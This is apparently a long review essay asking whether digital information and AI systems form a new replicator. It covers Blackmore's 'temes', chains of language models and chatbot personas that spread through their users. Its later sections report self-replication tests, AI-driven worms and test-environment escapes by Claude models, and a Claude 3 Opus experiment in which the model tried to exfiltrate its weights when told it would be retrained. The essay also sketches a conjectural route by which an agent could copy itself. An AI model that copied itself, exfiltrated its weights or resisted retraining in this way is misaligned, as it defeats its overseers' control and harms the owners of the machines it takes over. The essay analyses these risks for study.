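The pattern doesn't settle whether digital information is a new replicator. A printing press is also a product of human culture that makes copies, but it copies more human culture. Blackmore says she struggled with this question for years because she sensed that digital information was something new but could find no logical reason for thinking so. Eventually she went back to the requirements for evolution. On this view, a new replicator exists only when a new kind of machinery copies information, varies it and selects among the variants.

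Blackmore had been less strict in *Genes, memes, and temes/tremes*, a summary of her 2008 TED lecture. There she treats the contents of books, phones and computers as the beginning of the third replicator, and says that there are already plenty of temes. By that standard, even a printed novel might be a teme. Hardly anything on the internet meets her 2010 standard, because people wrote the texts, took the photographs and decided what to share. The later standard is more useful because one can check whether anything meets it.

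Blackmore gave a reader two definitions of a teme: "information copied, varied and selected by machine" and "the replicator involved when machines copy, vary and select digital information". People don't count as machines in either definition. She later tried renaming it "treme" because so many people misspelled "teme".

Neither of Blackmore's definitions mentions who supplies the machines' power and parts, so temes could exist while people supplied all the electricity and replacement disks. Blackmore accepts that people still run the power stations, and she wrote in a 2008 summary that temes will need people unless the machines that handle them can reproduce. In *Memes, tremes and the future of consciousness*, Blackmore (2014) wonders whether people might end up like mitochondria, the descendants of free-living bacteria that now provide energy inside our cells.

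### Objections from her readers

Blackmore worked out these definitions in 2010 while replying to comments on her essay. One reader, Hans-Cees Speel, asked what was special about temes. He saw no need for a third layer, because constitutions, government bodies and religions are also too complicated for any one person to understand and develop in ways nobody intended. Blackmore answered that institutions consist of memes, however far out of control they get.

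Her answer seems right, because a process can be out of people's control and still depend on them. A bank run, for example, can continue even though every depositor would prefer it to stop, but it can't happen without depositors.

Ilya Nosyrev asked why axes, cars and books weren't temes as well, given that stone axes show inheritance, variation and gradual improvement. Blackmore agreed that these things all have a similar status, and put most computer programs in the same group. Her test is whether a product can itself begin to copy, vary and select, so she doesn't separate digital technology as a whole from everything else.

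The roboticist Alan Winfield thought the word "teme" was premature. He pointed out that culture existed long before Dawkins named its units, whereas machines had not yet produced anything comparable that temes could be units of. He saw most of the internet as ordinary human culture in digital form. The nearest thing to a machine culture he could find was search engine indexes, which computers produce for other computers to use. But each company's index has its own form, so together they don't form a single shared culture. Blackmore agreed with him about the ordinary human material. She guessed that machines alone copied, varied and selected a tiny but growing amount of information, and asked whether any expert could measure it.

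Winfield also supplied the best example in the exchange, a group of mobile robots at the Bristol Robotics Lab that imitated one another's behaviour. The robots saw and heard one another only through physical sensors, so their imitations contained mistakes, which provided variation. Each robot's program picked which observed behaviours to perform, a form of selection, and later behaviours inherited features of earlier ones. Blackmore noticed that the robots qualify under the first of her two definitions but not the second, because movements and sounds are not digital information.

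The robots show that machines can copy, vary and select information without a person taking part in the individual steps, yet still have very little independence. People had built the robots and written their programs, and Winfield said the batteries lasted only about an hour and a half.

### Does a search engine do all three jobs?

Blackmore's main example was the search engine. In a 2009 magazine article, she argued that Google copies information, selects parts of it and combines them in new ways. She added that the results go to other programs as well as to people, so information can pass between machines without going through a human brain.

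In *Memes and the Singularity* (2009), a blog post, the neurologist Steven Novella quoted this passage and replied that people still complete the cycle, because they give the information context and put it to use. He also expected it to be hard to tell when replication had become fully independent of people, except perhaps in hindsight. The following year, when a reader praised search engines for helping him to follow up one idea after another, Blackmore similarly replied that he was still the one "wanting and choosing the information".

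A more basic problem with the search engine example is that copying, varying and selecting have to form a loop. A search engine copies web pages into its index and puts some of them at the top of a list, but the list is not a new version of those pages. Past searches affect later results, as Blackmore says, but that doesn't make one list the parent of the next. The loop usually closes outside the search engine, when people who run websites notice which pages rank well and write more pages like them. Nosyrev observed that some irrelevant pages reach the top through their structure and keywords. In such cases software does much of the selecting, but people may still write the variants.

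A program could replace the people who write the pages. It could generate 1,000 junk pages, check which ten rank highest, and make the next 1,000 by altering those ten. Nobody would need to read or choose a page, and the pages would meet Lewontin's three conditions. Blackmore's list of possible early temes includes automatically generated spam sites, along with some anti-spam processes and worms that their authors have abandoned. She offered these as signs of a beginning, but did not document a case in which the whole loop ran without people.

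In 2014 she still didn't know whether any information was being copied, varied and selected without human intervention. She added that if it was, then by definition we wouldn't know about it, except through its use of energy and computing resources. That doesn't follow, because people can observe a process without intervening in it. Biologists can watch bacteria breed without helping them, and Winfield could watch his robots. Evolution among machines might still go unnoticed if nobody looked for it.

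Blackmore seems less doubtful in the titles of her later work. In *Tremes*, she lists a 2015 article called "AI is already evolving beyond our control", although the newspaper that published it may have chosen the headline.

### Does it have to be a replicator?

*Dreams of memes and replicator machines* (2009), by the philosopher of biology John Wilkins, objects to the emphasis on replicators in general, and therefore to the idea of a third replicator. Wilkins was once enthusiastic about memes, but he came to think that the theory generalised from a special case, the digital code of DNA, and that culture contains almost nothing like it. Dawkins gave wearing a baseball cap backwards as an example of a meme, and Wilkins asks how many degrees "backwards" is and whether there is any leeway.

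Like Lewontin, Wilkins stresses that DNA can't copy itself, so he prefers the philosopher James Griesemer's term "reproducer", meaning a material thing that gives rise to others like itself through a cycle of development. In his view, cultural items evolve because people are usually their reproducers. If machines took over that role, he would regard them as another new reproducer, like every new species, and not as the third great step in the history of life.

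Wilkins is probably right that numbering the replicators adds little. His complaint about digital codes, like the other objections to memes, is weaker when applied to computer files. But his emphasis on the whole cycle from one copy to the next helps in judging her examples. For most files, that cycle includes a person who decides to share, download or install something.

### A biological comparison

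In *Information in the Biosphere* (2016), Gillings, Hilbert and Kemp reach a conclusion close to Blackmore's by comparing digital information with DNA. They place digital information in a series of major transitions in how life stores and transmits information, which also includes the change from RNA to DNA, the origin of multicellular organisms, and language.

Gillings and colleagues base part of their case on the quantity of digital information. In 2014, the world stored about 5 × 10^21 bytes, some 500 times as much as it would take to record the genome of every living person. Recording all the DNA in all the cells on Earth would take about 1.3 × 10^37 bytes. They estimate that digital storage will reach that amount in about 110 years if it keeps growing at 30 to 38% a year. The 110-year figure matches growth of 38%. Their other estimate of growth, a doubling every two and a half years,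 gives nearly 130 years.

However, the quantity of information is weak evidence that it is a replicator. A million photographs that nobody opens take up as much storage as a million that people keep sending to their friends.

Gillings and colleagues note that some of the 500 million tweets people sent each day became more common because others retweeted them, while many were never copied. Each download of a video also makes another copy. Digital items therefore differ in reproductive success, but in these examples people mostly choose what to copy. People also supply much of the variation. Wikipedia had been through more than 750 million edits, most of them deliberate, so Gillings and colleagues call the process more Lamarckian than Darwinian. The contest between computer viruses and antivirus software comes closest to doing without people, and they describe the selection there as mostly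 automatic.

They also explain that machines could produce variety by combining information, even though copying errors are extremely rare. In principle, a program can combine any digital information with any other, whereas most animals can exchange genes only with their own species. By 2016, programs could compose music in the style of Mozart.

Gillings and colleagues accept that digital systems cannot replicate without energy and instructions, but say that an animal or plant deprived of energy is in much the same position. However, an animal finds its own food, while a data centre relies on people to run the electricity grid. Gillings and colleagues expect digital information and people to become more closely integrated, rather than digital information doing without people. They see the possibility of either conflict or a partnership in which each does part of the work.

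### Dennett's counterfeit people

Near the end of his life, Dennett raised the possibility of reproduction much more urgently. In a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", AI systems that can pass for human online. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes him explaining that we might lose control of them because "unlike nuclear bombs, these weapons can reproduce". He adds that evolution is not restricted to living organisms.

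In the Tufts Now interview *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett calls evolution "the great conjurer" and describes the products of natural selection as ingenious and sometimes sly. If counterfeit people varied and the most persuasive ones left the most copies, they might become more persuasive without anyone intending it.

But "reproduce" here could mean that counterfeit people are easy to copy or that they can copy themselves. Spies can copy the plans for a bomb, but each new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, while a computer can run as many counterfeit people from the same files as its capacity allows. That makes them easy to copy, but it doesn't show that they can copy themselves, and the passages that Daily Nous quotes don't explain how they would.

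Dennett's proposed laws are mostly about what people do. He wanted to outlaw making or "passing along" counterfeit people, and to severely punish disabling the watermarks that would identify them. He would also have made companies liable for misuse of their products and of "the products of their products", so he evidently thought that such systems might have descendants of some kind.

Dennett modelled the watermark on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on many banknotes. Some photocopiers detect the pattern and won't copy the note, so they do a little selecting as well as copying. Dennett hoped that phones, computers and televisions would similarly detect watermarked counterfeit people and interrupt them with a warning. Machines would then be selecting among counterfeit people on a very large scale, though by a rule that people had chosen. As a side effect, any counterfeits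 without the watermark would gain an advantage.

### Text that passes between language models

When Blackmore wrote her essay, she could point to programs that recombined old texts into new essays or poems. Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, have since made this kind of variation routine. One model can also take another's output as its input, so a text can go through many versions without a person reading any of them.

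Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested what happens to texts passed along a chain of language models. They gave a model a text written by a person and an instruction, then gave its output to a fresh instance of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. Each chain's instruction was to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, to write a new text inspired by it, or to continue it. Six models, three instructions, 20 starting texts and five repeats produced 1,800 chains and 90,000 generated texts. Software scored every text for rudeness or "toxicity", positive tone, reading difficulty and length.

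Perez and colleagues then compared the scores at the start and end of the chains by fitting a straight line:

final score = *I* + *s* × initial score

If the slope *s* is 0, every chain is expected to end at the same score wherever it began. If *s* is 1, the original differences between texts survive in full. If *s* is between 0 and 1, repeating the process moves the score towards a fixed point at *I* / (1 − *s*), which they call an attractor. Its strength is 1 − *s*.

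Suppose *I* is 8 and *s* is 0.2 for reading difficulty. The attractor is then at 10. A text that starts at 20 should be at 12 after 50 steps and at 10.4 after 100.

Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense. Toxicity fell to nearly zero very quickly. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, which gave them more freedom, and weakest when they rephrased it. GPT-3.5 generally made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini generally made them longer.

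Results at the first step poorly predicted results at the fiftieth. When models wrote texts inspired by another text, Mistral-7B's were at first less toxic than Llama3-8B's, but after nine generations Llama3-8B's were much less toxic. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and newer ones may well have different attractors.

These results support Sperber's view that a tradition can be stable because the people who pass it on keep changing it in the same direction. Perez and colleagues, who took the idea of an attractor from the research tradition Sperber started, found that texts became more alike through rewriting rather than faithful copying. Each text still influenced the models' output, but the models' own tendencies increasingly determined the four scores.

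Those scores are quite coarse, however. A ghost story and a recipe could have the same length, difficulty and tone, so the convergence of the scores doesn't show that every chain ended up with the same content. The slopes also cover 50 steps at once. If half of an initial difference remained at the end, and each step had the same effect, each step would have preserved 98.6% of the difference left by the previous one. That would be very high heritability by the measure Godfrey-Smith uses, and selection could easily act on such differences.

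The experiment didn't include selection. Each text had exactly one successor, however good or bad it was, so no version could become more common than another. The models did the rewriting, and the chains changed by drifting towards attractors.

*Searching for Structure* (2024) reports a related experiment with made-up languages. The first models learned random words for combinations of shape, colour and number, and models in later generations each learned part of an earlier generation's language. Regular patterns developed. In one language, nearly all the words for one item end in "su", those for two in "pepi", and those for three in "pitite". Machines can therefore produce new structure while passing information on, as children may do when they learn a language. Here too, researchers set up the chain and decided which model learned from which.

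The texts in the telephone-game chains drifted because the models were told to write something. A program that duplicated the file 50 times would have produced no drift, so Sperber's exemption for forwarded messages still holds.

### Personas that spread through their users

When text passes from one chatbot to another outside the laboratory, a person often transfers it. Adele Lopez's post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) draws on a search through hundreds and possibly thousands of accounts, mainly on Reddit. A shorter version, CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, describes people who post on behalf of AI personas, the characters that chatbots adopt in conversation. The messages present the personas as sentient and repeatedly mention recursion and a quasi-religious idea called "the Spiral".

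Lopez calls these characters Spiral Personas and says that they convince their users to promote certain interests, including the "awakening" of more such personas. She says psychosis is the exception and many cases are fairly benign, although most seem parasitic to her. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up to her post, describes the personas as spreading between users and models through "seeds" and "spores". For example, a user might post a passage that a chatbot wrote, and a reader might paste it into another chatbot and get a similar character.

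The posts exist, and Lopez found the same unusual themes in many of them. It is much less certain that the personas are descended from one another. If many people discuss consciousness with the same model, its tendencies could lead many of those conversations to spirals independently, just as the chains of Perez and colleagues converged from different starting points. Searching for accounts that fit a pattern also can't show how common the pattern is.

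Accidental details would be better evidence of copying. Chain letters that mention a Gene Welch who lost his wife almost certainly share an ancestor, because nobody would invent that detail independently. Similarly, an odd name or misspelling that recurred across personas would be good evidence of a lineage if researchers could also trace the pasted text that connected them.

*Persona Parasitology* examines what the comparison of AI personas to parasites predicts. A reader who commented on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* doubted the comparison altogether. Users who believe that a persona is sentient may think they are giving humanitarian aid to a being in a precarious position, and the reader thought this looked more like misguided altruism than parasitism. The objection affects how we should regard the users, but in either case people do the copying by posting and pasting the text.

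Like a chain letter, a chatbot persona spreads only if readers are willing to pass it on. A chain letter's wording stays the same until somebody retypes it, but a chatbot can adapt its message to each user. A machine therefore provides much of the variation, even though people do the forwarding.

### Agents made of small text files

An AI agent might not need a person to forward its text. An agent harness is software that lets an AI model run commands and use tools. OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular early in 2026, keeps an agent's instructions, personality and notes in a few text files. These files total only about 50 kilobytes and are all that distinguishes one agent from another, since anyone can download the rest of the software. The model usually runs on an AI company's computers, which the agent reaches over the internet.

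Such an agent could in principle copy itself in four steps:

1. It rents or finds space on another computer.
2. It installs the harness there.
3. It uploads its text files.
4. It starts the new agent and gives it access to a model.

A model with 500 billion two-byte weights takes up a terabyte, 20 million times as much as the text files. So an agent that copied only its files would avoid the hardest part of copying a whole AI system. The files would be the replicator and the running agent the interactor.

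The agent could also produce variants, because it can edit its own files. It might add a note about which hosting companies ask for proof of identity, and the next copy would start with that knowledge. Any versions that were better at finding money and computers would leave more copies. This would be evolution by natural selection, and much of the variation would come from the agents' own attempts to solve problems.

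Most of this scenario is conjecture, although it has been observed that the files are small and that agents can upload and edit files. The rest assumes that agents can repeatedly open accounts, pay their bills and avoid being shut down without human help. An account with an AI company may be the hardest to keep, because the company can close it. This is an example of Taylor and Dorin's trade-off, because the agent is easy to copy only because it relies so much on its surroundings, and a copy that loses access to a model is just a short document.

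### Which jobs still pass through people?

The cases can be compared job by job.

| | Copying | Variation | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages in search results | Computers | Mostly people, increasingly programs | Ranking software, readers and website owners |
| Winfield's robots | The robots, by imitation | Errors in sensing and imitation | The robots' programs |
| Chains of Perez and colleagues | Language models, by rewriting | Language models | None |
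| Spiral Personas | Users who post and paste text | Chatbots and users | Mostly users |
| Agents made of text files (conjecture) | The agents | The agents, by editing their files | Whatever decides which agents keep running |

Machines have taken over copying more completely than variation or selection, but people often still start it. A computer copies a video for each person who clicks on it, and would make no copies if nobody did. Under Blackmore's criterion, copying must happen without a person deciding each time.

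Variation has changed the most since 2010. Language models can produce a thousand versions of a paragraph in the time it takes a person to write one, and nobody has to plan the differences. People still decide the purpose of many of these versions by writing the instructions, but one model can also write instructions for another.

Machines also select a great deal of information, through spam filters, search rankings and antivirus software. They usually apply standards that people have set, and people change the standards when they dislike the results. If a spam filter began to let through more fraud, people would soon update it. The filter is like a farmhand who picks breeding animals to a farmer's specifications, so that the breed develops to suit the farmer even though the farmhand makes each choice.

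Selection doesn't need a standard for judging copies, though. A self-copying program leaves more descendants if its copies are harder to find and delete, and this would continue even if everyone wanted it to stop.

Machines now copy, vary and select information, and in Winfield's laboratory they did all three together. In the other observed cases, the process still depends on people at some point. Website owners write pages to suit the rankings, researchers start the chains and end them after 50 steps, and a Spiral Persona stops spreading when its users lose interest.

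## Have programs copied themselves from machine to machine without human help?

Programs began moving themselves between networked computers in 1971, when Bob Thomas, an engineer at the American firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper for the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Creeper displayed a message daring people to catch it, then sent itself to another computer and kept running there. Thomas's version left no copy running on the old machine, so only one ran at a time. His colleague Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that kept the old copy running, and then a second program, Reaper, to find and delete the copies.

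In 1984, Fred Cohen, a graduate student in California, gave the usual definition of a computer virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself". In five trials on a shared computer, his experimental virus gained full control of the system in under an hour each time. The virus still needed people, because it spread only when somebody ran an infected program, but they helped it without knowing it.

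The worm of November 1988 spread to about 6,000 computers without human help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, had programmed it to check whether a machine already had a copy, but to stay anyway about one time in seven. Copies piled up until many machines were too busy running them to do anything else. The worm ran only on VAX machines and Sun-3 workstations, because Morris had prepared versions only for those two kinds of computer.

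In a 1994 essay, Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who had analysed the Morris worm, checked computer viruses against a list of properties that researchers had proposed as signs of life. Viruses reproduce, store a description of themselves, and have a metabolism of a kind, since they run on the computer's electricity. Spafford concluded that they came very close to qualifying as alive, but he thought this probably meant that the definition was faulty. Programs have been able to copy themselves without human action for decades, whether or not they count as alive.

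Later worms did far more damage. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, write that WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017, and that NotPetya caused over $10 billion in damage later that year. But each worm used a fixed set of methods chosen by its author, so fixing a limited number of software flaws was enough to stop it.

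### Tests of whether a language model can copy itself

A worm can be a single small program, but a working AI agent needs its weights, software to run them, and a harness, and a copy won't work without all three. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues) used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a broader set of abilities that also includes acquiring resources and coping with new problems. Most later tests have focused on copying.

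In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told two publicly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, to copy themselves. According to an article that SoylentNews reposted, Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine of ten. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals for the true success rates are wide, about 24% to 76% for Meta's model and 60% to 98% for Alibaba's, so Alibaba's model may not have been better at copying itself.

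The Fudan team's 2025 study was larger and found that 11 of 32 AI systems could replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 70% success rate from that work for a model with 32 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights). The models in the Fudan tests did copy themselves, but they already had access to the copy's destination, so the tests covered only the last part of what a worm does.

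*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests the steps of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks, grouped into 20 families, cover obtaining resources, getting hold of a model's weights, setting up the model on new computers, and staying in operation. Air and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

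That standard is generous, because a model that managed a task only 7% of the time would have a slightly better than even chance of doing it at least once in ten attempts. Replication also requires an agent to complete several steps in a row. An agent that managed each of four steps half the time would complete all four in about one attempt in 16. RepliBench tested the skills separately, so its scores don't measure how often an agent would complete the whole process.

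AISI's later results show fast improvement in the skills. According to Air and colleagues, success in its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, although AISI saw no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

### Which model ended up on the new machine?

Air and colleagues at the research organisation Palisade tested the whole sequence. They gave an agent one instruction, to take control of a second computer and set up a working AI model there, and nobody helped it after that. A run counted as a success if the new model responded to requests.

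Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best, succeeding in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse, or 81%. But it had no access to its own weights, which stay on servers that outside users can't copy from. It installed a different model, Qwen3.5-122B, whose weights anyone can download, so the copy contained nothing from Opus 4.6.

The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%), using a single graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. Qwen3.5-122B copied itself in 9 of 47 runs (19%).

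All these rates exclude refusals. If every run is counted, the rate falls to about 72% for Opus 4.6, 27% for Qwen3.6-27B, and 7% for Qwen3.5-122B, which refused 77 times in 124 runs. The lower figures better reflect what the models did with the instructions they received. They are a poor guide to what a determined person could get the models to do, since Air and colleagues could often get round Qwen's refusals by describing the task differently.

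The test included three versions of Claude Opus that Anthropic released between May 2025 and February 2026, the latest being Opus 4.6. All three took control of the second computer in nearly every run they attempted, and differed mainly in what happened after that.

| Model | Runs without a refusal | Copied the weights | Started the software to run them | New model responded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
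| Opus 4 | 36 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 37 | 32 | 26 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 34 | 29 |

Opus 4 usually failed to move the very large file, while Opus 4.5 moved it but seldom got the model running on the destination computer. Most of the improvement was therefore in the routine technical work of setting up software on somebody else's computer.

A copy that can't make further copies is a dead end in Dawkins's sense. To test whether copies could continue the chain, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada and let it spread to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy passed on the weights, the harness and the original instruction, then started the next copy. Three rounds of copying took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. This was one demonstration, so it gives little idea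 of how often such a chain would succeed.

In many more tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate was 19% in the first round, 9% in the second and 6% in the third. The later rounds began from a saved copy that an agent had set up successfully. The targets differed from round to round, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse. Exact copies of the weights should be as capable as the original, but Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models* that exact copying also means they cannot evolve.

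A population of copies grows only if each copy leaves more than one successor on average before somebody shuts it down. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 16 attempts to leave one successor, while at 33% it would need three. Air and colleagues put the time for each replication at 30 to 60 minutes, so even the lower rate might be enough for growth if there were plenty of suitable targets and nobody intervened.

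In a minority of the successful runs, the agent downloaded the same weights file from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, instead of sending the copy on its own machine. The researchers had not suggested this. By Godfrey-Smith's test, the new file is a replicate of the one on the website, not of the agent's own. This makes no practical difference as long as the files are identical. But if the agent's weights had changed since it was installed, the change would not be passed on, and if the website removed the file, the agent would have to copy its own.

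### A worm that shares its model

Guan and colleagues built a worm that copies itself without putting a model on every machine. They released it in an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices, after planting common weaknesses in all of them. In 15 seven-day runs, the worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines, and the longest line of descent was seven generations.

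The worm copied its agent software to every machine it reached, but copied a language model only to those with a suitable GPU. On the other machines, the agent software sent its requests to a model running on one of the GPU machines.

Like the agents made of small text files, a copy on a small device needs a model running somewhere else. Here the model runs on another infected machine, so no AI company can cut off access to it. Removing a GPU machine that runs the model would disable the copies that depended on it, unless they could reach another one.

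### Models on television boxes

GPU machines are expensive and fairly rare, but household devices are cheap and common. In an October 2026 Anthropic report, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman argued that small models may be only months away from being able to spread across such devices. Their evidence comes from several separate tests, and no single model did everything the tests covered.

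In one test, the researchers checked whether a useful model could run on such cheap hardware. They ran a model with 26 billion parameters on 15 unbranded Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each according to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026). According to Volný's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report, each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so they had to divide the model among all 15. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so an answer of 1,000 tokens would take about 43 minutes. The test did not show that the model could copy itself onto the boxes.

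In another test, the researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, the job of getting a model running on nine types of hardware, from small hobbyist boards and Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips. It succeeded on eight of them, though not every time. Volný reports a success rate of 45%, which rose when the model inherited notes from earlier attempts.

A third test, described in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*, measured spread across eight simulated Android devices running in Google's cloud. The model GLM-5.2 directed the copying and reached all eight devices in four of five trials, and seven in the other. None of the other publicly available models completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help.

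But GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it could not have fitted on the devices. It ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model with about one ninetieth as many parameters. Tom's Hardware concludes that Anthropic has not shown that a small model can copy itself across consumer hardware. Zhou and Freeman don't claim that it has, and Saxton quotes them as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

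The tests differ a good deal in what did the copying and what was on the new machine afterwards.

| Test | What did the copying | What it copied | Where the copies went | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan, 2024 | One model each from Meta and Alibaba | Itself | Wherever the researchers had given it access | 5 and 9 of 10 trials |
| Air and colleagues | Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | A prepared server with GPUs | 29 of 36 runs |
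| Air and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | A prepared server with a GPU | 16 of 48 runs |
| Guan and colleagues | A worm with a language model | Its software everywhere, its model only where there was a suitable GPU | A prepared network of 33 machines | 20.4 machines on average |
| Zhou and Freeman | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Eight imitation Android devices | All eight in 4 of 5 trials |

Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's performance in the simplified test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. They think small self-copying models may follow soon after. However, a more capable model would not make the television boxes faster. Volný reports that setting up a new copy would take 28 to 51 hours with a smaller model and 71 to 150 hours with a larger one.

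Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies to double over a period of days. If it doubled every four days, one copy would become 133,000 in a little under ten weeks. Volný gives that number as Anthropic's estimate of how many copies could run on a network of hijacked devices as large as Kimwolf, which already exists. Together, the copies would have at most about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre GPUs. That is less than a supercomputer has, but so many copies in so many homes would be hard to remove.

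### Orders, prepared targets and enormous files

The article on SoylentNews plays down the Fudan results as unsurprising because the models were following orders. That is a good reason not to say the models escaped, but it doesn't show that they needed human help to copy themselves. The Morris worm also did what its author programmed it to do, and people still call it self-replicating because nobody had to act each time it made a copy. In the chain from Canada to India, a person gave the instruction once, and after that each copy received it from the previous one along with the weights.

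Whether a model would start copying itself without an order is a separate question. Air and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao, in which more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under pressure in their work and controlled a cluster of computers. Starting another copy of a program is a common way to handle extra work on such clusters, so this may not be strong evidence of a general tendency to multiply.

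Air and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to send its weights elsewhere in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. Such attempts seem to depend heavily on the situation, which fits AISI's finding that no model made one spontaneously.

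A more serious limitation is that the researchers prepared the targets. Each target in Palisade's tests had a single, fairly easy weakness and none of a company's usual defences, and the instruction gave its name. Anthropic's imitation devices were left open on purpose. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and Saxton reports that they regard their results as an upper bound.

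Air and colleagues reply that AI models are getting better at breaking into computers anyway, and that the paper's main contribution is to show what can happen after a break-in. That seems reasonable, but it leaves out that a model spreading in the real world would first have to find machines it could both break into and run on. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle, but they did not test it.

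File size is another obstacle. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B take up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 30,000 times as much as WannaCry's main file, which is less than 4 megabytes. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours. Hintze expects that a current large model spreading secretly would be easy to detect because it needs so much storage and computing power.

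Air and colleagues are less confident. Data centres that run AI models transfer files of this size all the time, and the agents in their tests used several methods to do it, leaving no single pattern to look for. They also cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion, which is enough time for many rounds of copying. Both sides could be right, because a 119-gigabyte file would stand out in most offices, but the GPUs needed to run a model that large are more likely to be in a data centre, where the transfer would seem normal.

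### Has it happened outside a test?

AI agents have got into real computer systems by accident. Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the open internet during security tests and compromised three organisations. One model uploaded malware, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it before it was removed. Anthropic called this a containment failure.

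The Anthropic case shows how easily malware written by an AI model can get onto other people's computers, but the model itself did not spread. All 15 systems got the malware by downloading what the model had uploaded, and nothing in Android Authority's account suggests that any of them passed it on.

Anthropic found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, and extended the search to about 481 million records. Air and colleagues mention another incident, in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview got out of a closed test environment without transferring any weights. There appears to be no well-documented case of an AI model copying its own weights onto outside computers and continuing to spread, although a successful case might have gone unnoticed.

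### Running on unfamiliar machines

A worm doesn't need a language model to copy itself, and most of the AI systems in these tests were slower and less reliable at it than the worms of 1988 or 2017. A model adds the ability to work out how to run on a machine that nobody has prepared it for. Morris would have had to write another version of his worm for it to run on a third kind of computer. Volný describes a similar limit in Mirai, a 2016 program that used methods prepared in advance to take over a restricted range of household devices.

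Qwen3.5-9B succeeded on eight types of hardware without having a version prepared for each. It had to identify each machine, choose suitable software, and deal with errors as they came up. The agents in Palisade's tests also set up their copies differently from run to run. Guan and colleagues write that ordinary worms follow fixed logic, while their worm generates logic for each machine, so repairing one flaw may no longer be enough to stop it.

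Taylor and Dorin's trade-off between simplicity and range also applies to AI worms. Most of an AI worm's complexity is in its model's weights, which need a powerful machine to run. A worm with a capable model can adapt to many more kinds of computer, but far fewer individual computers are powerful enough to run it. The Morris worm ran on only two kinds of computer, but it was small enough to run on practically every machine of either kind.

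## Do self-copying programs evolve without people choosing among them?

When Qwen3.6-27B copied itself across four countries, the last machine ended up with the same weights as the first. As Hintze points out, exact copies can't evolve, even though some leave more copies than others. One may land on a fast computer that nobody checks, and another on a computer that its owner wipes the next day. But later copies don't inherit this luck, and identical files have no other differences for selection to act on.

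Copying errors could supply the missing variation, but they usually break programs. Many instructions refer to other parts of the program by position, such as "continue from byte 4,210". If an error inserts an extra byte near the beginning, everything after it shifts by one, so those instructions lead to the wrong places and the processor carries out whatever it finds there.

### Worlds built for mutation

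The ecologist Thomas Ray avoided the problem of brittle code by designing a simulated computer, Tierra, which he described in 1991. It had only 32 kinds of instruction. Jump instructions in its programs used a short pattern instead of a numbered position, and the machine went to the nearest matching pattern, so an extra instruction along the way usually did no harm.

Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and set the machine to make occasional mistakes. When the memory filled up, the machine deleted programs, generally starting with the oldest. Ray did not score the programs or pick any to keep.

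Programs of only 45 instructions soon appeared. They had lost the code for copying, but Tierra let programs run one another's instructions, so they used the copying code of longer programs nearby. Ray called them parasites. They took less time to copy and multiplied quickly, but they needed enough longer programs around them. Some longer programs later appeared whose copying code the parasites couldn't use, and then others that used the parasites' processor time to copy themselves.

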